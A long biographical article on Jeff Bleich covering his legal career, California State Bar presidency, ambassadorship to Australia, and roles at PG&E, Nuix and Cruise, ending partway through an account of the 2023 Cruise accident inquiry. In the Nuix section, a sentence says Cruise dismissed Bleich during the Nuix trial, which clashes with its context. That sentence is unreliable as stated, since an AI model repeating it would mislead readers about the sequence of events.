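# Jeff Bleich: career in law, diplomacy and technology companies

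## Education, clerkships and work as a lawyer

Jeff Bleich (born 1961) is an American lawyer and former US ambassador to Australia. Since August 2026 he has been international special envoy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*, he took up the post when Elena Leichty succeeded him as general counsel.

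Some of Bleich's job titles need explaining. A general counsel runs an organisation's legal department but isn't always its most senior lawyer. When Anthropic hired Bleich for that role in 2025, he reported to a chief legal officer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm’s Funding Push* (2025). A law clerk is a young lawyer who works for a judge, usually for a year, on research, case summaries and draft opinions. A special master is someone a court appoints to handle defined tasks in a complex case. The State Bar of California, which Bleich led in 2007–08, is closer to a regulator than a professional club. The state legislature created it in 1927, and it describes itself as an arm of the California Supreme Court that admits, disciplines and regulates lawyers. Anyone who practises law in the state has to belong to it.

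### Training and clerkships

Bleich graduated from Amherst College in 1983 with a degree in political science. He put off graduate school for a year to take a public policy fellowship in St. Louis, where he became involved in juvenile justice, and then earned a master's degree in public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School. He received his law degree in 1989 from Berkeley, where he was editor-in-chief of the *California Law Review*.

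Bleich clerked first for Abner Mikva (1989–90), a former Democratic congressman who sat on the federal appeals court in Washington. He first approached Barack Obama while recruiting for Mikva. He then clerked for Chief Justice William Rehnquist (1990–91), one of the most conservative members of the Supreme Court. Bleich recalled in Super Lawyers' *‘Just a [Supreme] Thrill’* that, as "a Democrat from Berkeley", he thought the invitation to interview was a clerical mistake.

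Rehnquist probably did not choose clerks mainly for their ideology. A clerk from the 1993–94 term, interviewed for the University of Virginia School of Law's *The Chief Remembered*, had asked him about ideology before taking the job. Rehnquist answered that he mostly wanted people who would get along with him and his permanent staff for a year. The clerk thought he was joking but later decided he had been entirely serious.

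Supreme Court clerks typically work eighty-hour weeks, according to *‘The Chief Is Eating My Sandwich’* (Knopper, 2017). Among other duties, they read petitions from parties who want the Court to take their case and recommend whether a justice should vote to hear it. Rehnquist's clerks met him at 9:30 each morning to go over their work. Other justices' clerks wrote bench memos, which prepare a justice for oral argument, but Rehnquist wanted to be briefed aloud. He would appear without notice, name a case, and take the clerk responsible for it on a brisk walk across the Capitol grounds. He also set artificially tight deadlines because he believed anyone can write well with enough time. These are other clerks' memories, and the details may have differed in Bleich's year.

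Bleich then moved from Washington to The Hague, where he was legal assistant to Judge Howard Holtzmann of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1991–92). The two governments had set up the tribunal in 1981, as part of settling the hostage crisis, to decide claims between them and their citizens. Bleich also served as a special rapporteur to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, also in The Hague, and in 1993 published an article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* on an expert group's work at the court.

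### Munger, Tolles & Olson and the State Bar

In 1992 Bleich joined Munger, Tolles & Olson, a Los Angeles firm with an office in San Francisco, and in December 1995 he became a partner. As a litigator, he handled complex civil suits, appeals, media law and intellectual property. He also taught at Berkeley's law school from 1993 to 2006, mainly constitutional law and seminars on human rights, habeas corpus and appellate advocacy. He rose through the ranks of the bar associations and was president of San Francisco's in 2003.

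On 20 July 2007, the State Bar of California's Board of Governors met in Santa Monica and elected Bleich president of the Bar. About twenty members heard three colleagues discuss the Bar's future and then voted by secret ballot, according to the State Bar's *Minutes, Board of Governors Special Meeting* (2007). WorkCompCentral reported that he won on the first ballot and planned to strengthen the young lawyers' division and interest more young people from under-represented minorities in legal careers. According to Yarbrough's *To-Do List* (2007), his broader aim was to win the trust of lawyers, many of whom saw the Bar as a faceless and expensive bureaucracy. In his inaugural speech, he called for more pro bono (unpaid) legal work.

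The *Daily Journal*, California's legal newspaper, judged Bleich's year as State Bar president a success. In *Outgoing State Bar President Presided Over Unusually Productive Year*, DeBenedictis (2008) credited him with helping to increase funding for legal aid and the Bar, and with steering through two major and controversial programmes to protect the public.

Under Bleich, the State Bar of California's board revived a task force's proposal to require lawyers without malpractice insurance to tell their clients so. A client who wins a malpractice suit against an uninsured lawyer may be unable to collect anything. The board had rejected the proposal by 9 votes to 8 on 26 September 2007, days before Bleich took over. At his first regular meeting, in November, members voted 10 to 9 to narrow it to cases in which the law already required a written fee agreement. They then declined to vote on the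 narrowed version and sent the question to a committee, according to the State Bar of California's *Minutes, Board of Governors Meeting* (2007). In May 2008 the board adopted a disclosure rule by 16 votes to 4, and six of the ten members who had wanted to narrow the proposal in November voted for it. The board also promised to study how to make insurance cheaper and how else to compensate clients whom uninsured lawyers had harmed, according to the State Bar of California's *Minutes, Board of Governors Meeting* (2008).

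Under the State Bar of California's *Proposed New Rule 3-410 of the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2008), lawyers who knew or should have known that they had no malpractice insurance would have to tell the client in writing at the time of engagement. In August 2009, the state Supreme Court adopted a rule covering most clients, ending what Yarbrough (2009), in *State Supreme Court Adopts Malpractice Rule*, called a "long and often rancorous debate".

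The second programme posted disciplinary charges against lawyers on the Bar's website, including charges on which no State Bar judge had yet ruled. A lawyer who defends colleagues in disciplinary cases opposed the policy at the July 2008 meeting. The board voted 14–8 against postponing the matter until September, then passed the policy 18–4, according to the State Bar of California's *Minutes, Board of Governors Meeting* (2008).

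It is hard to tell how much of this was Bleich's doing. The insurance proposal came from a task force that predated his presidency, and he presided over the votes on both programmes but is not recorded as voting. Still, the board had split almost evenly in November and reached a large majority by May, and DeBenedictis credited him with the change.

The legal aid money came through a change in the rules for lawyers' trust accounts. California lawyers keep small or short-term sums of client money in pooled bank accounts, and the interest pays for legal services for the poor. A law of October 2007 required lawyers to use banks that paid these accounts rates comparable to those other depositors received. According to Williams and Choy's *Interest on Lawyers Trust Accounts (IOLTA) Proposed Rule of Court*, a 1981 Supreme Court order stood in the way of carrying out the law. In November 2007 the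 board under Bleich petitioned the court to rescind the order.

At the same November meeting, the board unanimously backed a refusal to give bar examination data to law professor Richard Sander's research group. It also declined to endorse a resolution, which the American Bar Association had requested, condemning the punishment of lawyers in Pakistan. The members agreed that Bleich could speak on Pakistan, but only as a concerned individual.

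He wrote more freely in his column for the Bar's journal, where he attacked the hourly billing used by most large firms, presumably including his own. He called it "corrupting to our profession" because it rewards slowness, while lawyers should, under ethics rules, settle a client's problem cheaply and efficiently. ABA Journal's *Calif. Bar Prez Says Billable Hour System ‘Corrupting’ to the Profession* quotes his further point that even an honest lawyer's choices fall under suspicion, since the client can't know whether the extra hours were necessary.

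Bleich was also a trustee of California State University, the state's large public system of teaching campuses, from 2004 to 2009, the year he joined the White House staff. He was vice-chair of its board from 2006 to 2008 and chair in 2008–09. Calitics' *The New State Bar President, Jeff Bleich, Understands Progressivism*, a sympathetic blog entry of the time, listed the vice-chair post among his credentials.

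### The Hong Yen Chang petition

After serving as ambassador in Canberra (2009–13), Bleich returned to Munger, Tolles & Olson. In his best-documented case from this second period at the firm, the client could not personally benefit from the outcome.

Hong Yen Chang came to the United States in 1872. According to Chin's *Hong Yen Chang, Lawyer and Symbol*, he was twelve and belonged to a group of young men whom China sent abroad for a Western education. He graduated from Yale and, in 1886, from Columbia Law School. New York refused him admission to the bar in 1887 because he was not a citizen. A New York judge then issued him a certificate of naturalisation, the state legislature passed a law that let him reapply, and in 1888 he became the first Chinese lawyer in the country. He moved to California to serve San Francisco's Chinese community and applied for admission to the bar there.

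The California Supreme Court denied Chang's motion for admission to the bar in a two-page decision in 1890. It did not object to his character or paperwork. State law admitted lawyers from elsewhere only if they were citizens or had declared in good faith that they intended to become citizens, and the court read this to mean that applicants must also be eligible for citizenship. The federal Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 barred courts from naturalising anyone from China, so Chang's New York naturalisation certificate was void, and he was neither a citizen nor eligible to become one.

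In an interview with Lawdragon (2015), Bleich mistakenly said that the State Bar had denied Chang admission. The State Bar did not exist until 1927, and Chang was refused by the same court that Bleich later asked to reverse the decision.

Law students at the University of California, Davis, began the effort. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court will be asked to reconsider bar applicant's rejection* (2014) reported that by May 2014 they had approached the State Bar and were preparing to go to the court. Munger, Tolles & Olson took the case without a fee and filed the petition late that year. Accounts differ slightly on whom the firm represented. Lawdragon's interviewer credited Bleich with representing Chang's family, while Chin, the students' faculty adviser, says the firm represented the petitioner, the students' Asian Pacific American Law Students Association. Chin, who was directly involved,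 is the better authority, though Chang's descendants did support the effort.

Bloomberg (2015) asked Bleich, in effect, why Chang should receive a law licence after his death. Bleich conceded that the admission was symbolic, but he thought it was a valuable sign of California's "commitment to a fair and open court" at a time when the legal profession was becoming more international and the state did a great deal of business with China. He also told the *Los Angeles Times*, in a remark that the California Bar Journal reprinted, that he wanted to address "a stain on California's judicial history". The state Senate had unanimously called for Chang's admission, and the State Bar made him an honorary member.

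On 16 March 2015 all seven justices granted the petition. The California Supreme Court's *Chang on Admission* (2015) is much longer than the 1890 ruling it repudiates, and most of it is history. The justices described the anti-Chinese laws of the period and the state constitution of 1879, which barred companies and public bodies from employing Chinese workers, and listed their own court's decisions upholding such measures. They then showed that little of the legal basis for the 1890 ruling remained. Congress had repealed the Exclusion Act in 1943. In 1972 the California court had held that a ban on noncitizen lawyers was "constitutionally indefensible", and the US Supreme Court agreed a year later. In 2014 the California court had admitted an undocumented immigrant under a new state law. The justices concluded that Chang's exclusion was "a grievous wrong" that had denied him equal protection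 of the laws, since apart from citizenship he was by all accounts qualified.

The 1972 decision had already changed the rule for living applicants, so the ruling mattered mainly because a court admitted its own error. Bleich later presented it that way. Bleich and Feinberg (2015) wrote in *"A Candid Reckoning With a Sordid Chapter" of History* that courts rarely make amends for profound failures of the past. Bleich and two co-authors told the story again in the newsletter of the California Supreme Court Historical Society (contents listed in At the Lectern, 2015).

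### Dentons and work for the courts

Bleich moved to Dentons, a large international law firm, in March 2016, and "partner" is the safest description of his role there. The firm announced him as a partner, and the American Law Institute's *Jeffrey L. Bleich* also calls him one. Stanford Law School's *Hon. Jeffrey Bleich*, a biography from 2026, calls him an "equity partner", meaning one who owns a share of the firm. Some accounts give his title as "group CEO", which may have been a name for the head of one practice group, but neither biography suggests that he ran Dentons.

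His practice now focused more on cybersecurity, trade and international disputes, and he continued his pro bono work. In *F.P. v. Monier*, which the California Supreme Court decided in November 2017, he represented a victim of domestic violence who had sued her abuser, and won a second unanimous ruling from that court. In a speech about the court, *Remarks of Jeff Bleich at the First Annual Conference*, he joked that it might be his only chance to address so many of its justices without losing.

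Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, one of the seven justices in the Chang case, made Bleich vice-chair of the commission revising the professional conduct rules for California lawyers. From 2014 to 2018, he also chaired the committee that advised Governor Jerry Brown on choosing judges. The federal trial court in San Francisco appointed him special master in *In re Capacitors Antitrust Litigation*, a dispute over international price-fixing in capacitors, small components that store charge in electronic devices. The case was a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles the preliminary stages of related suits from federal courts around the country. Judge James Donato, who was in charge of the case, identified Bleich as special master in a May 2019 order.

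Bleich mediated the Facebook biometrics case, in which users sued the company for collecting face-recognition data from their photographs. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced a $550 million settlement in principle in January 2020, and the final settlement was $650 million.

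## The White House and the embassy in Canberra

### The campaign against youth violence

Bleich's first national post was running a nonprofit, the National Campaign Against Youth Violence. His biographies often get this wrong. *Ambassador Bleich*, a profile from the US embassy in Canberra, listed him as director of the "White House Commission on Youth Violence" in 1999, and other profiles call it a council. There was a White House Council on Youth Violence, but Bleich didn't run it.

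On 17 August 1999, four months after the massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado, President Bill Clinton introduced Bleich as executive director of a campaign that Clinton hoped would change behaviour as Mothers Against Drunk Driving had (Clinton, *Remarks on Public Service Announcements on School Violence*, 1999). Two months later, Clinton told his domestic policy adviser to form and chair the White House Council on Youth Violence, which would coordinate federal programmes. He named four cabinet officers as members and described the Campaign as a separate nonprofit (Clinton, *Memorandum on the White House Council on Youth Violence*, 1999). Sonia Chessen, a civil servant, led the Council's staff, according to Youth Today's *Newsmakers* (2000).

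Youth Today, a newspaper for people who work with young people, covered the Campaign closely and with little deference. It reported that Clinton had admired *From Children to Citizens*, a 1987 book on juvenile justice that Bleich co-wrote, and phoned him from Air Force One to offer him the job. Bleich at first hoped to raise $15 million, but by April 2000, according to Youth Today, he had $300,000 from private donors and $100,000 from the Justice Department. That month the Campaign announced a 34-member board, including senior executives of AOL, Disney and NBC, and opened a fifteen-city programme in Memphis.

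Bleich had planned on at least $3 million a year for the Campaign, but it took in only $1.1 million in 2000. He resigned in early 2001, having remained a partner at his law firm throughout. The Campaign closed in 2002 because it lacked $300,000. Youth Today's *Stop the Campaign* attributed much of the failure to a crowded field and the loss of a patron in the White House.

The harshest criticism concerns the period after Bleich left. In June 2001 the Campaign promised twelve community groups $25,000 each, but a year later none of them had received any money. Mistrett (2002), in *Broken Promises Hurt CBOs*, complained about this on behalf of an organisation that worked with one of the twelve, but she credited Bleich and a colleague with successful launches in Memphis and St. Louis and with raising corporate money. Bleich was not responsible for the unpaid grants, though the Campaign was already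 well short of its budget when he handed it over.

### Obama's campaign and the White House staff

Bleich owed his next two public posts to Barack Obama, and accounts of how they met differ. In the usual version, Bleich tried to recruit Obama as a clerk for Judge Mikva. J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in the San Francisco area that interviewed Bleich in September 2009, reported that they met while competing for the same job in Washington. Mikva gave a third account in DePue (2014), *Interview with Abner Mikva*. He said he had sent a clerk, possibly Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, to sound out Obama, then the new president of the *Harvard Law Review*. Obama declined because he wanted to go back to Chicago and run for office.

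The dates fit Bleich better than Kagan. When Obama became president of the review in February 1990, Bleich was working for Mikva, and Kagan had left more than two years earlier. Mikva, recalling events from about 25 years before, said he wasn't sure about Kagan.

Bleich co-chaired Obama's national finance committee and his California campaign in the 2008 race. Kohn, in *Obama nominates new ambassador to Australia*, put Bleich's own donations to the Obama campaign at more than $16,000, which is right only if it includes money for the party. Bleich's disclosure to the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record (2009), lists $4,400 for Obama's own committee and $12,200 for the Democratic National Committee, given through a joint fund. He also gave $2,300 to John Edwards, a rival for the nomination, in early 2007, and the same sum to Hillary Clinton in July 2008, after she had dropped out. These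 donations are a poor measure of his value to the campaign, since a finance co-chair's main job is to get other people to give.

In March 2009 Bleich took leave from his firm and joined the White House staff as special counsel to the president, a job he held for about six months. He was a staff lawyer who dealt with confirmations, personnel and other sensitive matters. Little of what he did there is public, but he told J. Weekly that it included legal work on security and health issues. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, says that he pressed for the use of Australian expertise in planning the response to the H1N1 flu outbreak and in managing California's wildfires.

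### Nomination and confirmation

Obama nominated Bleich, who had raised money for him, as ambassador to Australia on 11 September 2009. Presidents of both parties often make ambassadors of their fundraisers. The Washington Times (2009) reported that political appointees had held about 30 per cent of ambassadorships since the Kennedy administration. More than half of the ambassadors Obama had named by late 2009 were political appointees, according to figures from the diplomats' union in ABC News' *Top Obama fundraisers get posts*. The Center for Public Integrity later counted 556 people who had gathered donations for Obama. About a third of them, or their spouses, had joined the administration, and two dozen had become ambassadors. A White House spokesman replied that "being a donor does not get you a job in this administration", but that it didn't rule anyone out either.

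Presidents are especially likely to appoint friends as ambassador to Australia. Of the 23 ambassadors that the United States Studies Centre reviewed, only five were professional diplomats. One of the friends, the shopping-centre developer Melvin Sembler, was accused of buying the post with a $100,000 contribution to George H. W. Bush's campaign, but the Centre judged him effective.

The best argument for appointing a president's friend as ambassador is that he can reach the president. Bleich's predecessor, Robert McCallum, was close to George W. Bush, and decided to leave partly because he had no such tie to either candidate in the 2008 election. But a friend may be unprepared for the job. In his first appearance at Australia's National Press Club, McCallum admitted that he hadn't read the ANZUS treaty, the 1951 defence pact on which the alliance rests. Bleich knew Australia a little from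 several visits, the first to take depositions for a client in Sydney and Melbourne.

In *Nomination of new United States ambassador to Australia*, Prime Minister Kevin Rudd (2009) "warmly" welcomed the choice and cited Bleich's background in law and foreign policy, although Rudd was said to prefer career diplomats for Australia's own embassies.

Kohn expected Republican senators to question Bleich hard about his work for Obama, but they didn't hold up his nomination. On the evening of 10 November 2009 the majority leader, Harry Reid, asked for unanimous consent to take the nomination out of committee and confirm it, and nobody objected. The Congressional Record shows no debate and no separate vote, so some accounts overstate the event by describing a voice vote, as does the embassy's statement that the Senate confirmed him "unanimously". Bleich presented his credentials on 26 November and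 served until 12 September 2013.

### Ambassador to Australia

The embassy's official biography of Bleich, its own head, credits him with a great deal. It tends not to distinguish between what happened in Washington, what happened while he was there, and what he did himself.

The largest event of his tenure was the "rebalance", Obama's decision to shift diplomatic and military resources towards Asia and the Pacific as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. In Canberra on 16 November 2011, Obama and Prime Minister Julia Gillard announced that US Marines would train in rotation near Darwin, on Australia's north coast, starting with about 250 and building up to 2,500. American aircraft would also use airfields in the Northern Territory more. Obama explained the wider policy to the Australian Parliament the next day.

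The two governments made these decisions. According to the embassy, Bleich helped to guide Australia's part in the Pentagon's review of where to station its forces, which led to the Darwin arrangement. This supporting role is plausible for an ambassador. He also had to defend the policy in public. In The Politic's *An Interview with Jeff Bleich, U.S. Ambassador to Australia*, he denied that the United States wanted to hold China back, and said that "Australia can have many friends, but it has one ally". According to the United States Studies Centre, he considered carrying out the rebalance his greatest achievement in Canberra.

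The Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty lets approved companies and agencies in the United States and Australia exchange many kinds of military equipment without a separate American export licence each time. George W. Bush and Prime Minister John Howard signed it in September 2007, the Senate consented in September 2010, and it came into force in May 2013. The embassy says Bleich helped to "drive" it through the Senate. He may well have lobbied for it, but the text was finished before his posting began.

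In September 2011, the foreign and defence ministers of Australia and the United States declared that the two countries would consult each other if a cyberattack threatened either one's security. The declaration was important because it extended the ANZUS treaty, a Cold War pact, to a kind of attack its drafters couldn't have imagined. The United States Studies Centre makes the usual claim that Bleich oversaw the incorporation of cybersecurity into the treaty, but the ministers made this change by declaration and didn't amend the treaty.

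Bleich and Australia's science minister signed an agreement extending the two countries' long-standing partnership in tracking spacecraft. It included new dishes and support for NASA's Mars rover mission. NASA would have needed its Australian station regardless of who was ambassador.

Bleich told Lawdragon that he worked with the US Trade Representative to take up the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve countries. He said that other countries had the idea and that Australia was already involved. Lawdragon wrote in the same interview that he "laid the framework" for the agreement. Even his own account may overstate his part, since Obama had announced that the United States would join the talks on 14 November 2009, twelve days before Bleich took up his post. As ambassador, Bleich expected ratification by early 2014 at the latest. The negotiators finished in October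 2015, and President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, before the agreement took effect.

Exports are a better-documented success. American exports to Australia rose by more than 40 per cent between 2009 and 2011, and another 20 per cent in the first nine months of 2012, according to a speech to diplomatic staff in Perth that Vote Smart reproduces. The speaker, probably Hillary Clinton, gave the mission some of the credit. The embassy also reported beating all its export targets. However, 2009 was a recession year, which makes the later growth look larger, and the unusually strong Australian dollar made American goods cheap.

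Bleich seems to have been an energetic ambassador. He visited every state and territory within four months, helped victims of the 2011 Queensland floods, and went on *Q&A*, a live television programme where members of the public question guests. He told The Politic that ambassadors used to avoid unscripted appearances, but that people now wanted "authenticity and real answers". The government's internal procedures frustrated him, and he complained of having to fight for decisions that everyone already agreed on.

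Bleich described the disagreements with Australia as relatively modest. The United States wanted better access for its sugar, beef and stone fruit, and he was trying to overcome Australian reluctance to use foreign cloud-computing services. When The Politic's interviewer suggested that Washington had done too little about climate change, Bleich blamed the Senate for blocking Obama's carbon-market bill.

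A potentially more awkward episode began in November 2010, when WikiLeaks started publishing confidential American diplomatic cables. Some from Canberra contained blunt criticism of Rudd, who was by then foreign minister. The embassy had sent several of the most damaging ones before Bleich arrived, but he had to deal with the embarrassment they caused.

Bleich started a row in April 2013 with a Facebook post, "Stopping the Game of Clones", which asked Australians to stop downloading *Game of Thrones* illegally. Delimiter's *US ambassador begs Australians* (2013) quotes his figure of about 4.28 million downloads of one episode in 2012, roughly equal to its television audience. He wrote that Australians were among "the worst offenders". He rejected the excuse that they had to wait for new episodes, since the show was now legally available within hours of its American broadcast.

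That was true only for people who subscribed to Foxtel, the pay-television company that held the Australian rights, as Broadly explains. It quotes one reply asking how to pay for the third season legally. HBO's president of programming was less indignant than Bleich, and had called the piracy a "compliment" and thought it helped DVD sales, according to BGR's *American diplomat begs Australians to halt Game of Thrones piracy*. MacNeill (2016) sorted the many replies by the kinds of justification people gave, which included attacking their accusers. Bleich had a fair point about copyright, but many Australians felt that the seller was treating them badly in this case.

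Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister, called Bleich "the best US ambassador ever sent to Australia". The United States Studies Centre, where Bleich has held an academic post, quotes the remark without a date or occasion, so the original source would be better. In 2013 the State Department gave him its Sue M. Cobb Award, a prize for ambassadors from outside the career diplomatic service. Together with the export figures and the absence of any serious diplomatic quarrel, this suggests that he did the job well, but it doesn't show that the alliance would have developed very differently under someone else.

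### Later public roles

As ambassador, Bleich was honorary co-chair of the Fulbright programme's Australian branch alongside the prime minister, according to the Australian-American Fulbright Commission's *Welcome to the new U.S. Ambassador* (2009). The programme pays for academic exchanges between the United States and other countries. In November 2014 Obama appointed Bleich to the board that oversees it worldwide. He served until 2020 and was chair from 2016 to 2019.

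He also kept his Australian connections, including the chairmanship of the software company Nuix. In 2018 Flinders University in Adelaide founded a research centre in his name, which at first studied the US alliance in digital technology, security and governance. It is now the Jeff Bleich Centre for Democracy and Disruptive Technologies. The Pacific Council, a foreign-policy organisation in Los Angeles, lists him as the centre's chair.

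On 30 May 2017 Bleich launched his only campaign for statewide office, running for lieutenant governor of California. The office has few powers of its own, but its holder sits on the California State University board, which Bleich had once chaired. Another candidate, Eleni Kounalakis, had also been an ambassador under Obama, in Hungary. California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election, although people often describe Bleich's defeat as a loss in a Democratic primary. In the June 2018 primary, Kounalakis won about 24 per cent of the vote and Ed Hernandez, another Democrat, about 21 per cent. Bleich came fourth, behind a Republican, with about 10 per cent. Kounalakis won the general election in November.

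## Leading roles at PG&E, Nuix and Cruise

In April 2019, ten months after losing the primary and having left Dentons, Bleich joined the board of a bankrupt power company.

### PG&E

PG&E supplies gas and electricity to 16 million people in northern and central California. Its neglected power lines had started wildfires that killed nearly 130 people, and it filed for bankruptcy on 29 January 2019. In April it announced an almost entirely new board.

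Accounts differ on which PG&E board Bleich chaired, because the name refers to two companies with overlapping boards. PG&E Corporation is the parent of Pacific Gas and Electric Company, the utility that runs the grid. According to PG&E (2019), Bleich chaired the utility's board, while Nora Mead Brownell, a former federal energy regulator, chaired the parent's. Bleich was an ordinary member of the parent's board.

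The new directors appointed Bill Johnson, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, as chief executive. They set up a $100 million housing fund for people who had lost their homes, and by October 2019 had settled with two of the three groups of wildfire claimants. Brownell said the directors met at least once a week. These were collective decisions, so it's hard to credit any of them to Bleich personally. His own contribution may have drawn on his time in Canberra. In an interview with The Planning Report (2019), he recommended Australian strategies for making the grid more resilient.

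His most visible task was defending the blackout of October 2019, when PG&E cut power across much of its territory so that its lines wouldn't start fires in high winds. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the company, summoned PG&E's leaders to a hearing the following week. Bleich, who lived in one of the affected towns, said that the shutoff had achieved its main goal of reducing the risk of fire (CPUC, 2019). But he conceded that PG&E's website had failed, that this had overloaded its call centres, and that some customers felt "justifiable anger". He told the commissioners that "this is not the old PG&E" and that Johnson and the other top managers were the right team. By the following spring, Johnson had announced that he would leave after 14 months in the job.

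PG&E announced that only three of its 14 directors would stay once the bankruptcy was over. *PG&E Purging Most of Board in Fallout From Bankruptcy, California Wildfires* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reports that most of the others were to serve until then, but that Bleich left immediately, on 1 May 2020. The article gives no reason. The governor and other critics had been pressing for directors with expertise in safety. Since almost all the directors were leaving, his departure is little evidence of how well he performed.

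Bleich had helped to oversee PG&E for most of its bankruptcy, but he was no longer a director when the bankruptcy court confirmed the company's plan on 20 June. The plan put $6.75 billion in cash and about 22 per cent of the reorganised company's shares into a trust for fire victims, and paid $11 billion to settle insurers' claims, according to PG&E's *Form 8-K* (2020).

### Nuix

Nuix is an Australian company that sells software for searching and analysing large amounts of data in investigations. Bleich was its chair when it offered shares to the public in late 2020. A company listed on the Australian stock exchange must promptly tell the market anything likely to move its share price, a duty called continuous disclosure. One exception is that a company may keep a forecast prepared for its own managers confidential if a reasonable person wouldn't expect it to publish the forecast.

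Nuix's prospectus of 18 November 2020 forecast revenue of A$193.5 million for the year to June 2021. It also forecast an annualised contract value, the yearly worth of its contracts, of A$199.6 million by the end of that period. Nuix reaffirmed both figures on 26 February and 8 March 2021. On 21 April it cut the revenue forecast to between A$180 million and A$185 million, and the contract value forecast to between A$168 million and A$177 million. The contract value forecast fell by 11 to 16 per cent and the revenue forecast by 4 to 7 per cent, though the revenue cut got most of the attention.

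The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, sued Nuix on 28 September 2022. It alleged that Nuix had misled investors by reaffirming the forecasts, and had broken the disclosure rules by withholding weak half-year figures and more pessimistic internal forecasts. ASIC also sued Bleich and the other four directors, alleging that they had failed to act with reasonable care and diligence. It asked the court to fine the directors and ban them from managing companies.

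Cruise dismissed Bleich during the final week of the trial, which ran from 20 November to 15 December 2023. The judge then took more than two years to work through over 11,000 pages of evidence, and apologised for the delay. On 23 April 2026, he dismissed the whole case and provisionally ordered ASIC to pay the defendants' costs (Goodman, 2026, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Nuix Limited*).

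A forecast that turns out to be wrong is legally misleading only if the company lacked reasonable grounds for it at the time, and ASIC failed to establish that Nuix lacked them. A temporary pandemic measure, in force until 22 March 2021, had also relaxed the disclosure rules on both dates when Nuix reaffirmed its figures.

The claims against the directors depended on a breach by the company, so they failed when Goodman found none. Bleich won completely, but his win did not depend on a finding that he had been a careful chair. ASIC has appealed against the ruling on Nuix but not the one on the directors, so the case is over for Bleich.

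### Cruise and the accident of October 2023

Bleich joined Cruise in 2020 as chief legal officer, with responsibility for policy and government relations as well. The company, about 79 per cent owned by General Motors (GM), was developing autonomous vehicles (AVs) to use as taxis. It began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver in September 2021 and charging them in June 2022. Both steps required permits from state agencies, so Bleich's work was important to the company.

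At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching nearly 8 miles per hour.

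Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. But it thought an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on.

The most detailed account of what Cruise did next is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state utilities commission. Early news reports blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong but didn't show the dragging. Its senior staff concentrated on correcting the story.

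At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, a director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car appeared to have moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees attended a 6:00 meeting where this was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They decided not to correct what Cruise had told the press. Its communications staff kept telling journalists well into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop" immediately after the impact.

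By 6:28 a.m. staff also had a 45-second video, taken from nine cameras, that showed the dragging. They planned to play it to officials and then answer questions, believing it would "speak for itself".

This went badly wrong at the first important briefing, at 10:30 with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two people remembered that he also paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging, although notes from the preparatory meeting show that Bleich's deputy had called it the "biggest issue". Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon.

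Bleich attended the next briefing, for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), at 11:30. The DMV's director was already due to visit Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the company's fleet. Bleich and David Estrada, the head of government affairs, sat with the director while Wood played the video remotely. The DMV later said that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees said that they had played the whole video, one thought they hadn't, and an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Nobody disputes that Cruise failed to tell the DMV that its car had dragged a person.

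Later that day, Cruise showed the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, this time without technical trouble. They noticed the second movement, had Wood replay the video up to half a dozen times, and asked about it. This suggests that the bad connection mattered at the earlier meetings. It also makes the earlier silence harder to excuse, because when regulators asked nothing about the worst part of the accident, someone should have wondered whether they had seen it.

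The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about the safety of the whole fleet, and that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement, which the DMV had learned about from another agency. Cruise stopped its driverless services everywhere within days, and recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software.

### The Quinn Emanuel inquiry

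Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, some more than once, and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They interviewed no regulators, and a few former employees declined to talk or didn't reply. When memories conflicted, the lawyers relied mainly on documents from the time.

Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination", an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what Cruise owed them. But it said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide the dragging from the DMV while giving the full video to NHTSA and showing it to the city on the same day.

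Some evidence pointed the other way. Colleagues reported that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, and one had reportedly said something like "we dodged a bullet". The investigators replied that this relief doesn't prove there had been a plan. That is fair, but a finding of "not established" is weaker than a finding of innocence, particularly from a law firm that was working for the companies and hadn't heard the regulators' side.

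#### Bleich's part

Most of the criticism of "leadership" doesn't mention Bleich. Quinn Emanuel's main finding about him in particular is that he was not involved enough.

Bleich told the investigators that he hadn't known about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting. He said he had watched the officials' reactions rather than the video, and left still unaware of the dragging. The investigators treated his ignorance before the meeting as fact. This counts against the idea that he deceived the DMV, but it does little to defend his preparation. He had skipped the preparatory meeting for the DMV briefing. He had also joined the online "war room" where Wood posted his message, though the investigators didn't establish that he had read it.

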